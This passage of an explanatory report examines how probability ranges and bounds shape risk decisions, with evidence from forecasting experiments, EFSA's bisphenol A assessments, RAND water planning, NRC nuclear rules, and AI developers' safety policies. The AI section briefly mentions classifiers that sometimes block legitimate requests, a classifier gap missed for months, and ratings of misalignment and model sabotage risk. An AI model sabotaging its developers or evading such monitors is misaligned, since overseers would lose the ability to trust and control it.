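Ambiguity aversion predicts that a range will make people more cautious. A company that would refuse the $20 million safeguard at a probability of exactly 1% might buy it at "0.1% to 10%", because paying a fixed price avoids the unknown odds. But the urn experiments offer an easy alternative with known odds, which forecasts usually don't, and the evidence on forecasts is less clear. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, concluded that decision-makers are "not necessarily 'ambiguity averse'" when they use forecasts. In one of their studies,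 participants judged a range more useful for decisions when the probability was high, and a single figure more useful when it was low, as it would be for most novel AI hazards.

After the event, participants also tended to blame forecasters less, and find them more credible, if they had given a range. That may be fair, since a forecaster who admits uncertainty claims less. But this tendency also gives assessors a self-interested reason to write "0.1% to 10%" when they could defend "1% to 4%". These results show participants' opinions about forecasts, not what they would have paid to act on them.

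### Choices with money at stake

The strongest evidence on choices comes from weather forecasting. The title of a 2012 paper by the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc gives its main finding: *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes in full a related experiment on road salting. Its task was adapted from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, an earlier study by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues in which non-specialists played the same role.

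LeClerc analysed data from 284 students in his experiment, each of whom managed a town's roads for 120 imaginary winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night. If the manager didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the penalty was $6,000. The break-even probability was therefore 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%, calculated the same way as for the AI company's safeguard. LeClerc paid participants a dollar for every $1,000 they had left above a set balance, so good play earned about $5 to $10.

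All participants saw a predicted temperature. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, another saw it as a number of days in 100, and a third saw a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on correctly applying the 17% threshold. The table covers the 150 participants who saw accurate forecasts first and poor ones later. The two error columns count only nights when the chance of freezing was between 10% and 23%, close to the threshold.

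| Added to the predicted temperature | Average shortfall from the best policy, per night | Salted when it wasn't worth it | Didn't salt when it was worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Chance of freezing, as days in 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% |

People who saw a chance of freezing made better choices overall than people who saw only a temperature. When LeClerc made the forecasts less accurate, the first group also salted more often, while the second salted less often. But the remaining 134 participants saw the poor forecasts first, and for them the four formats made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved.

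The last column matters most for a safety decision. Near the threshold, participants who saw a percentage spent less money on unnecessary salt but failed to take a worthwhile precaution in 65% of cases, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance of freezing probably looked low. LeClerc says an earlier study also found no benefit from explicit probabilities when they were low but still high enough to justify the precaution. The AI company's 2% threshold would look even lower.

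Participants also seldom worked out the break-even threshold. Of the 155 who received a chance of freezing, only two described weighing the cost against the penalty when LeClerc asked about their strategy. The few who reported a cut-off put it between 27% and 31% on average, well above the actual threshold of 17%. People given a probability still need a threshold to compare it with, so an assessor who prints "0.1% to 10%" would do well to print "break-even: 2%" beside it, although LeClerc didn't test that format.

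People in the advice condition did not do significantly better than people without advice, even though the advice was always right on average. They didn't know how the computer reached its answer, much as a manager or board that sees only a colour on a risk matrix doesn't know the probability behind it.

This is good evidence that uncertainty information can change choices. But the experiment compared forecasts with and without a single exact probability, and didn't test ranges. If people misjudge the threshold when they have an exact chance of freezing, a range that spans the threshold is unlikely to make the task easier.

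### What rounding loses

Other research seems to count against ranges. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues reported that forecasts of geopolitical events from a large tournament became less accurate when rounded into coarse categories, so the finer distinctions had contained information.

The finding clearly counts against the likelihood categories of a risk matrix. Suppose an assessor can reliably tell a 1.5% hazard from a 4.5% one. The matrix puts both in the 1% to 5% band, and a company that uses the band's midpoint of 3% buys the $20 million safeguard for each. The expected loss from the first hazard is only $15 million, so the company wastes $5 million. The error would barely change a common accuracy score, which squares the difference between probabilities, because 0.015 squared is 0.000225. At low probabilities, rounding can therefore lose more money than the accuracy score suggests.

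The tournament result also counts against ranges if the assessor replaces a well-founded estimate of 4.5% with "1% to 5%", because the range then discards knowledge just as the category would. An assessor who gives a best estimate with the range keeps that knowledge, and van der Bles and colleagues found that this format also preserved trust. But the tournament's forecasters could learn how good their estimates were because their questions soon had known answers. Their skill doesn't show that anyone can tell 1% from 4% for a harm that has never happened.

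### Stating one probability of catastrophe

A public argument in 2026 was about what listeners infer from a single figure. In September, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". People in the field call this kind of figure P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the number "sounds scientific" and lends authority to the claim.

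Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains why this might happen. Among people who often discuss AI risk, "a 20% chance" may mean something like "unlikely, but far from impossible". Most other people are used to seeing experts' probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, where the numbers come from a known procedure, and they assume that probabilities about AI risk do too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits the number was a guess.

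This is an argument, not an experiment, but parts of it are testable and some existing results are relevant. In Kerr and colleagues' UK study, people who saw no range or caveat still rated a forecast of deaths as somewhat more uncertain than a current figure, so people don't take every expert number at face value. But the difference was small, and the researchers didn't ask participants how they thought the forecasters had produced the number.

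Valentine lists some ways to avoid the false impression. The speaker can explain that no good models exist before giving a number, but other people usually drop the explanation when they quote it. She can say "a small but serious chance", but this leaves out her estimate, and the climate studies suggest that listeners would attach very different numbers to the phrase. She can also quote a survey of researchers instead of her own view, or decline to give a figure. The experiments on trust suggest avoiding a vague statement that nobody can be sure, because such caveats damaged trust more than numbers did.

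Valentine doesn't suggest giving a personal range, such as "somewhere between 1% and 30%". A range like this is short enough to quote in full, but people could still quote only one end. For example, Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower bound, but Shendruk's article reports it as "a one in ten chance" and moves the deadline from a decade away to 2030.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) doubts that exchanging P(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. Forecasters normally earn trust by setting a deadline and waiting to see whether they were right, but nobody could check a forecast of extinction that way. Harford also describes a mainframe computer manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask what form that power would take. Even an accurate forecast could have failed to warn the company about laptops. A range would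 have failed in the same way, because the company had asked the wrong question.

### From students to a safety board

None of these experiments involved a board deciding about an AI hazard. Board members seem likely to misread "very unlikely" too, since people misread it in every language that Budescu tested. They may be more numerate than the volunteers, but numeracy did not remove motivated reading. Board members also have stronger motives than the volunteers, since they may own shares in the company whose release they are judging.

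The results on trust are probably the least likely to apply to a board. Most participants saw one figure from a source they would never meet, whereas a board knows its assessor, can question her, and may hear from her every month. The ranges in the experiments were also much narrower. Even in the widest one in the van der Bles experiments, a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000, the upper end was about 13 times the lower, compared with 100 times for the AI company's range.

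The experiments on choices differ from a board's decision most obviously in their stakes. People may be more careless with a few dollars of prize money than with $20 million. On the other hand, the road-salting students made 120 decisions and learned the temperature after each one, while a board may decide about a novel hazard once and never find out whether 1% or 8% was nearer the truth. The students could also only salt or not salt, whereas a board can order more tests or delay a release. If a range has any practical effect, it may well be to lead a board to do one of those things, which an experiment with only two options could not detect.

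A more direct experiment would give experienced risk managers the same evidence about a hazard and randomly assign them to see a likelihood category, a single probability or a range. They would buy the safeguard, refuse it or pay for a test, with real money at stake, and the safeguard's price would vary. In the running example, a range that people understood and used should lead to more tests at $20 million than at $0.5 million or $200 million, where the whole range favours one choice. If the range increased testing at every price, the managers would be reacting to the appearance of uncertainty and not to whether the threshold falls inside the range.

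## Ranges in food safety, water planning and nuclear regulation

Food safety authorities, water agencies and nuclear regulators have acted on uncertain estimates for decades. Their documents record the estimates, the decisions and the rules used to turn a range into an action, and sometimes show whether a single figure would have led to the same decision. These organisations had more evidence than someone assessing a harm that has never happened, because they could use animal experiments, climate models and records of equipment failures.

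### Food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives scientific advice on food to risk managers, the officials at the European Commission and in national governments who decide how to act on it. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains how EFSA's panels should identify the limits of their knowledge and work out what these mean for their conclusions. Under the principles in a companion document, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, every assessment must consider uncertainty, but panels can choose their methods.

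According to EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, a panel generally expresses its overall uncertainty as a probability, a probability distribution, a probability bound or a range from a standard scale, and separately describes any uncertainty it could not quantify. EFSA discourages giving a range for a quantity without a probability, because such a range "lacks a defined meaning" (*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*). For example, a panel should not write that people consume 2 to 9 micrograms of a chemical a day, but it can write that there is a 90% probability that they do. The running example's range of 0.1% to 10% is already a range of probabilities, so it has a meaning in this sense. The estimate that the harm could cost $500 million to $2,000 million would need a probability.

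These ranges can still come from discussion instead of calculation. For the *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, the working group set its probability ranges by consensus. A consensus range may be narrower than the spread of the members' views, so a risk manager can't tell from it how much the experts disagreed.

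Uncertainty has changed EFSA's advice on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used to make some plastics and resins. The advice takes the form of a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without an appreciable health risk. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* describes how a panel set it in 2015. The panel started from a dose of 609 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, at which BPA affected the kidneys of animals. It then divided by 2.5 for differences between animals and people, by 10 for differences among people, and by a further 6 for uncertainty about other effects:

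609 ÷ (2.5 × 10 × 6) = 609 ÷ 150 ≈ 4 micrograms per kilogram a day

The factor of 6 came from an evaluation of less certain harms, such as changes in the mammary gland. The panel judged that these harms approached "likely" at doses of 100 micrograms and above, which is about a sixth of 609. Without this factor, the tolerable intake would have been about 24 micrograms.

The panel's rule was to cover the lowest dose at which the likelihood of other effects approached "likely". A cannot-rule-out rule would have been far stricter, because the panel would have had to allow for every effect that the studies could not exclude.

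The extra factor did not change the panel's overall conclusion. EFSA found in 2015 that BPA exposure raised no health concern for any age group (Ramírez, Merkel and colleagues, 2023, *Risk assessment of food contact materials*), and a higher tolerable intake would have made that conclusion easier to reach. The European Union still tightened its rules in 2018. It banned BPA in polycarbonate cups and bottles for infants and young children, which EFSA's conclusion alone did not require, and cut the legal limit on BPA passing from plastics into food from 0.6 to 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of food. Regulators derive such limits from the tolerable intake, so the factor of 6 probably made the new limit several times stricter.

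After adopting the 2018 guidance, EFSA reassessed BPA in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023), using a much more sensitive effect, on immune cells in mice. It estimated a probability of 57% to 73% that some other effect starts at an even lower dose, so it raised the total uncertainty factor from 25 to 50. The new tolerable intake was 0.2 nanograms per kilogram a day, 20,000 times lower than in 2015.

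The probability range accounts for a factor of 2 in that drop, and most of the rest came from basing the limit on a different health effect. The factor of 2 did not change the conclusion, because people's dietary exposure was two to three orders of magnitude above the new limit and would have been at least 50 times a limit twice as high. The Commission's December 2024 ban on BPA in most materials that touch food would probably have gone ahead without the extra factor.

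Authorities' disagreement over bisphenol A was far larger than the uncertainty EFSA expressed. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* reports tolerable intakes that differ by a factor of 250,000 and attributes much of the difference to the difficulty of choosing suitable studies. EFSA's range of 57% to 73% describes one panel's uncertainty after it had chosen its studies.

The evidence that risk managers use these ranges comes mainly from their own accounts. In EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice ‘more transparent and robust’*, the head of its risk assessment department reported that risk managers in areas such as plant health said uncertainty analysis helped them make decisions. According to EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, officials at a 2021 workshop also said accessible uncertainty information was useful. Both accounts were relayed by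 EFSA, which introduced the method. The BPA opinions are better evidence of an effect on the advice, because anyone can remove the extra factor and redo the calculation.

### Water planning

Water agencies have to decide on pipes, wells and recycling plants decades ahead, and climate models give different projections of how much rain will fall. *Tools for risk assessment under uncertainty* (2018), a review by New Zealand's National Institute of Water & Atmospheric Research (NIWA), contrasts two ways of using risk analysis: predicting the future and acting on the prediction, or looking for a plan's weaknesses, monitoring events and adapting. NIWA associates the second approach with deep uncertainty, including cases in which experts can list possible futures but can't rank them by likelihood.

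Robust decision making takes this second approach. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, applied it with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and reusing more than six times as much wastewater by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but had not yet considered climate change. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes the analysis, which went roughly as follows.

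1. **Many plausible futures.** The team combined projections from 21 climate models. By 2030, summers could be 0.1 to 2 degrees Celsius warmer, and winter rain and snow could be anywhere from 10% higher to 20% lower. The team then built a computer model of the local water system and simulated 200 futures with declining precipitation, which also differed in such things as urban development, groundwater conditions and the cost of imported water.
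2. **A candidate plan.** They ran the 2005 plan through each future and added up the costs of supplying water and of any shortages over 35 years. They treated a total above $3.75 billion as unacceptable, which allowed for costs up to 20% higher than the agency expected. The plan exceeded this limit in about 120 of the 200 futures.
3. **A search for the conditions of failure.** A statistical search showed that the plan was likely to be very expensive if three things happened together. Precipitation had to fall sharply, climate change had to have large effects on imported supplies, and less water had to seep into the local groundwater basin.
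4. **A revised plan.** The team compared eight alternatives. In some, the agency made extra investments at once. In others, it also tracked its reserves and added measures if the five-year average fell too low. Allowing the original plan to change in this way cut the number of failures from about 120 to 30, and making all the proposed improvements immediately eliminated almost all of them.

The agency could then choose how many failures to tolerate, given the staff time and political effort that early action would take. This decision rule uses a limit on time and effort instead of a probability threshold, and the people who set the limit partly determine which plans pass.

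The plan's 120 failures in 200 futures do not give it a 60% chance of failing, because the team had left out futures with more rain and chosen the others to cover many combinations of assumptions, whether or not they were equally likely. A manager who prefers the plan with 30 failures because it fails less often is in effect giving every future the same weight, which is the same assumption as the flat distribution the method was meant to avoid. The comparison needs no weights if the plan with 30 failures fails only in futures where the other fails too. Otherwise, it could still be the more likely to fail.

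In the running example, the candidate plan would be to release the model without the safeguard. On average, that costs more than the safeguard whenever the probability of the capability times the probability of an attempt exceeds 2%. If the capability is 50% likely, an attempt probability above 4% is enough. If the capability is 10% likely, the attempt probability would have to exceed 20%, the top of its range. The search would therefore point the company to testing for the capability before release. Waiting and adapting would be riskier for the company than for a water agency, because water reserves fall gradually, whereas the AI harm might come without warning.

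### RAND's workshops

RAND also studied how people responded to the analysis. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documented workshops with the agency, and *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) summarised the results. The agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives took part and answered surveys during the sessions.

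The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and robust decision making. The traditional scenarios were four stories about the future, which combined a wetter or a drier climate with success or failure in meeting the plan's goals. In the drier climate, the agency had shortages in 19% of years if it met its goals and in 42% if it missed them. Lempert reports how participants rated these scenarios and the ones that the robust method's statistical search produced:

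| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenarios from the statistical search |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The participants preferred the harder method for planning but doubted that they could explain it to decision-makers. This would be a serious problem for an assessor whose board has twenty minutes to discuss a hazard.

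After a fourth workshop, which compared ways of presenting the robust analysis, 35% of participants said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious, 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75% had become more confident in the planners' ability to manage the effects. The rise in perceived likelihood is a little worrying because, while some participants may have learned something new about the climate, others may have read a chart showing many failed futures as a probability. Participants had also just sat through the researchers' presentation, and there was no comparison group that had seen something else.

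Lempert says the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in water efficiency in the near term, monitor performance and adapt later. According to RAND's brief, the agency also used the results to explain its plan to partners and to argue for more aggressive action. These are the researchers' accounts of their own project, but they describe a change to an actual plan.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the range of futures. RAND points out that the agency was in a "fortuitous position" because it expected many local measures, including efficiency, to be cheaper than imported water. An investment that saves money in nearly every future doesn't need an analysis of uncertainty to justify it, just as every decision rule gives the same answer when the whole range lies on one side of the break-even probability. The analysis may have mattered more for the timing of the investment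 and the decision to keep revising the plan.

*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* lists several methods related to *robust decision making* and describes them as most common in water planning. In info-gap decision theory, planners ask how wrong their best estimate can be before a plan fails. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways are maps of the actions planners can take in sequence and the conditions that would require them to switch from one to the next. In decision scaling, planners first find the climate conditions under which a plan fails, then use climate models to judge how plausible those conditions are. Working out a break-even probability before asking where the evidence lies relative to it is a similar approach on a small scale.

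Planners can avoid choosing one probability, but all these methods still depend on which futures they include and how extreme those futures are. Lempert, Berry and Tanverakul (2023) warn in *Elicitation of Climate Information to Support Water Agency Planning* that climate models may underestimate the full scope of future change. They describe RAND's work with San Francisco's water utility on expert elicitation as another source of information.

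### Nuclear regulation

American nuclear engineers have more detailed probabilities than food scientists or water planners. A plant's risk assessment combines smaller failures, much as the 1975 Reactor Safety Study did. Engineers put a probability distribution on each failure rate, which gives a distribution for how often the reactor core would be damaged.

A company that wants to change how it runs its plant, for example by testing certain valves less often, can use such an assessment to support its request. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, explains how in Regulatory Guide 1.174. In 2018 it issued a third revision, which NRC said expanded the discussion of uncertainty. The company compares the increase in core damage frequency with these guidelines:

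| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total frequency |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

Parallel guidelines, with limits ten times lower, apply to large early releases of radioactive material.

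The company first compares the mean of the distribution with these limits. The mean is a single number, but it depends on the width of the range. Suppose the estimated increase has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.5 in a million. If the 90% range runs from a third of the median to three times the median, the mean is about 0.6 in a million, and the request falls in the most lenient row. If the range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, the mean is about 1.3 in a million, and the company also has to show that the plant's total frequency is acceptable, even though the median is the same.

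Engineers can also underestimate the mean if they forget that several components share the same unknown failure rate. Suppose a plant has two pumps of one type, and each fails on 0.1% or on 1.9% of demands, with equal probability. The mean is 1%, and multiplying 1% by 1% gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. But both pumps have the same rate, so the correct figure is the average of 0.1% squared and 1.9% squared, which is about 0.018%. The NRC therefore wants companies to account for the shared rate or show that it is unimportant to the decision.

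The mean covers only the uncertainty that engineers put into the model. The NRC considers this adequate for uncertain failure rates, but not for doubts about whether the model is right or complete. For those, the company has to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly affect the result. It must identify the alternatives that would make the proposed change look unacceptable and either test them or explain why they don't apply. A reasonable alternative is one that the technical community broadly accepts and has at least as sound a basis as the original assumption.

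In imprecise-probability terms, this resembles the worst-case rule on a restricted credal set. The company calculates a mean for each defensible model, and the least favourable mean should still meet the guideline. An assumption that few experts accept doesn't qualify, so a single pessimist can't determine the result. But the NRC doesn't apply the rule strictly. If an alternative gives a bad result, the company can also compensate with extra monitoring or other measures.

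Under the same procedure, the company in the running example could not justify going without its safeguard just by choosing a distribution whose mean is below the break-even probability. The uniform and log-uniform distributions over the same range have means above it, and the company would have to explain why neither was reasonable. Years of operating experience can help settle such questions for a plant. If a harm has never happened, every distribution might count as reasonable, and the procedure would then lead the company to buy the safeguard or find some other precaution.

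The NRC has several further ways to deal with what remains uncertain:

- **More scrutiny near the limits.** The closer a result is to a limit, the more detail the company has to provide. If a result is far below the limit, a simple calculation of an upper bound may be enough.
- **Slower changes.** The NRC expects a company to phase in a change when uncertainty is higher, and to monitor the equipment so that it can detect problems early.
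- **Cautious classification.** In some applications, companies treat a component as highly important to safety unless there is compelling evidence that it is not. This is a cannot-rule-out rule, inside a system whose main comparison uses means.
- **Defence in depth.** A plant has successive layers of protection, partly because an accident may happen in a way that no analyst has thought of.

The limits are approximate, and the NRC describes the lines between the regions as "intentionally blurry". Its staff also weigh the safety margins and the quality of the analysis, so a mean just below a limit doesn't guarantee approval. A company that approves its own changes under an NRC-accepted process has less freedom and must treat the guidelines as not met if it exceeds them.

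These provisions show that uncertainty can change what a company must do. But they are instructions, so they don't show how often a wide distribution has led the NRC to refuse a request or a company to withdraw one.

### What the three fields share

Each of these organisations gave decision-makers more than a bare range. EFSA's panels divided by 6 or by 2 to account for uncertainty, RAND counted the futures in which costs passed a limit, and nuclear companies take a mean and then test its assumptions. In each case, someone had to choose a number that did not come from the evidence, such as the $3.75 billion limit, but the choice was visible, so other people could dispute it or repeat the calculation with a different number.

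The uncertainty also seems to have changed the size or timing of an action more often than it stopped the action altogether. BPA's tolerable intake fell, the water agency invested earlier and planned to adapt, and nuclear companies can proceed in stages with more monitoring. A risk matrix with one likelihood category gives people little reason to look for such intermediate options, but a range can prompt them to look if the organisation has a procedure for it.

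The evidence for these effects varies in quality. The BPA calculations and the NRC's rules are public documents that anyone can check. The reports that uncertainty information helped officials and water managers come from the officials and managers themselves, or from organisations that promoted the methods. The evidence about the water agency's change of plan is of intermediate quality, because the agency did decide to invest, but it is RAND's own researchers who attribute that decision partly to their analysis.

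## Ranges and bounds in decisions about AI models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk matrices and also covers what a developer should do once it has an estimate. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. Georgetown University's CSET, where Lohn works, considers this duty relatively vague and explains that the Code supplies the detail. Developers may follow the Code or show compliance in another way, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duty took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not begin enforcing it until August 2026, so enforcement has had little time to clarify the text.

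### Formats for an estimate

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The table applies four of the permitted formats to the running example, a $1,000 million harm with a probability of 0.1% to 10%.

| Format | The example in this format | Does the reader see the 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "Moderate" | No |
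| Cell of a matrix | "Unlikely", "high impact" | No |
| Numerical band | 0.1% to 10%, $1,000 million | Yes |
| Probability distribution | Log-uniform from 0.1% to 10%, mean 2.15% | Yes, along with an assumption about the shape |

The Code has no preferred format, so a developer who has estimated a likelihood of 0.1% to 10% may report either that range or "unlikely".

### A safety margin of unstated size

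Under Measure 4.1, a developer decides in advance what makes a risk acceptable and then applies that criterion with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, testers may not have discovered everything a model can do. Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first take other steps, such as adding safeguards or restricting the release.

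Suppose the company in the running example will accept a probability of harm of up to 2%. Its range includes values above and below 2%, so the decision depends on how the company sets the margin.

| How the company applies the margin | Figure it compares with 2% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No margin, geometric mean of the range | 1% | Acceptable |
| Geometric mean times 1.5 | 1.5% | Acceptable |
| Geometric mean times 3 | 3% | Not acceptable |
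| Upper end of the range | 10% | Not acceptable |

The last row seems the most natural reading, since a margin that stops short of 10% leaves out uncertainty that the company itself has reported. That reading would make the margin equivalent to the worst-case rule. But the Code calls only for an appropriate margin, without giving a size or formula or specifying which point of a range it starts from. A developer therefore has some reason to report a narrow range or a single word, because an honest wide range makes the line harder to meet.

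The line may be a tier of model capability rather than a probability. For the risks that the Code lists by name, developers have to define such tiers and may add estimates of risk. A company could then decide whether to release a model without using its range for the probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues include how to determine acceptable risk in their survey of the field's open problems.

Numerical margins have proved hard to use. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", meaning roughly that tests should give warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale below a dangerous threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports in the policy's public history that by October 2024 it had found that its tests in one domain did not explicitly aim to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and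 rough predictions instead.

One passage in the *Safety and Security Chapter* does use an upper bound. In many cases, it commits developers to using at least state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by a less advanced method. This cannot-rule-out rule governs the choice of tests and safeguards, so a developer who can't rule out a risk has to use better methods but may still release the model.

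### Safeguards for a danger that nobody could exclude

Anthropic applied a cannot-rule-out rule to a whole model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy requires stronger protections for a model that reaches a capability threshold, and for one that Anthropic has not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections for that threshold are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

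Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. The company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections. It answered two related questions at about the same time:

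| Question | Anthropic's answer | Protections used |
|---|---|---|
| Does Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, need ASL-3? | No, its gains did not approach the threshold | ASL-2 |
| Does Claude Opus 4 need ASL-3? | Not determined | ASL-3 |
| Does Claude Opus 4 need ASL-4? | No | ASL-3 |

In each case the company in effect compared an upper bound with a limit, but it gave no number for either. Clean test results can't lower an upper probability to zero, so Anthropic must have had some tolerance in mind. An outsider can infer only that this tolerance lay between the company's upper probabilities for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, neither of which is public.

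Under the worst-case rule, the company in the running example could do without the $20 million safeguard if it showed that the dangerous capability was less than 10% likely. An attempt to exploit the capability is at most 20% likely, and 10% of 20% is the break-even 2%. If the safeguard cost $2 million, the company would have to show that the capability was less than 1% likely. A rule that refers only to "ruling out" a capability does not account for the safeguard's price.

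The ASL-3 decision had large practical effects. Anthropic added AI classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of help with weapons, initially only biological ones. It offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run the model. These controls include requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting outgoing data, which makes the weights harder to copy unnoticed. The protections required extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if it later found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

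Uncertainty may not have been the only cause of the change. After launching its previous model, Anthropic had already decided to give its next, most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary, because it wanted to have them ready early and start improving them. The test results for Opus 4 gave it another reason to do so. Still, a company that required proof of danger would have released the model under the old protections, as would one that entered its best guess in a risk matrix, if it guessed that the model fell short of the threshold.

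OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires extra safeguards under OpenAI's own policy. In the system card, the safety report published with the release, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called the step precautionary and gave no probability. The safeguards included classifiers that ran on all conversations and training to refuse dangerous requests. The following month, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, again without definitive evidence.

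### Rules under pressure

A cannot-rule-out rule distinguishes between models only while tests can show that some of them have not crossed the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding this difficult for a different threshold, which concerned a model's ability to automate AI research. The company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

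The policy required a model that crossed the threshold to have a written case identifying the risks from misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In effect, it again acted on an upper bound, this time by publishing a report as a precaution.

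Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which introduced regular Risk Reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

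The timing doesn't prove that the difficulty of ruling things out led to the rewrite, but the episode points to a weakness of cannot-rule-out rules. As models approach a threshold, the rule requires increasingly expensive precautions. A company can respond by paying for them, finding better tests or changing the rule.

A company can also move the threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons so that it would more closely track the threat the company was concerned about. Mowshowitz worries that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. In the running example, this would be like raising the 2% line because the evidence could not bring the range below it. A company may have good reasons to move a threshold, and Mowshowitz accepts that rules must be able to loosen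 when the evidence supports it. But he wants a much higher bar for such changes, especially when a decision is pending.

### What "low" can mean

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to mid-July. Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the headline ratings are words such as "low" and "very low". Two commentaries show that the same rating can reflect quite different evidence: Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which is written from a cybersecurity perspective.

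| Risk | Rating | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developers would find unacceptable | Low | The argument's separate claims support "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because of increased uncertainty |
| Models automating research and development | Low | Anthropic has less conviction than before, because its best tests have saturated: models score so well that the tests no longer measure progress |
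| Help with known types of chemical and biological weapons | No higher than low | Anthropic raised its past assessment after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months |

A manager deciding where to spend money would want to tell these two ratings apart, because better tests might change the rating for automated research, while the weapons rating depends on whether the classifiers are working. That dependence also shows that buying a safeguard doesn't remove a hazard as completely as the running example assumes.

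Anthropic's misalignment rating is the clearest case of uncertainty changing an official AI risk assessment. It rose from "very low" in February to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the increase. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's account, since an incident can make a company less sure of its earlier argument. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell a well-established low risk from a probably very low risk with a large allowance for error.

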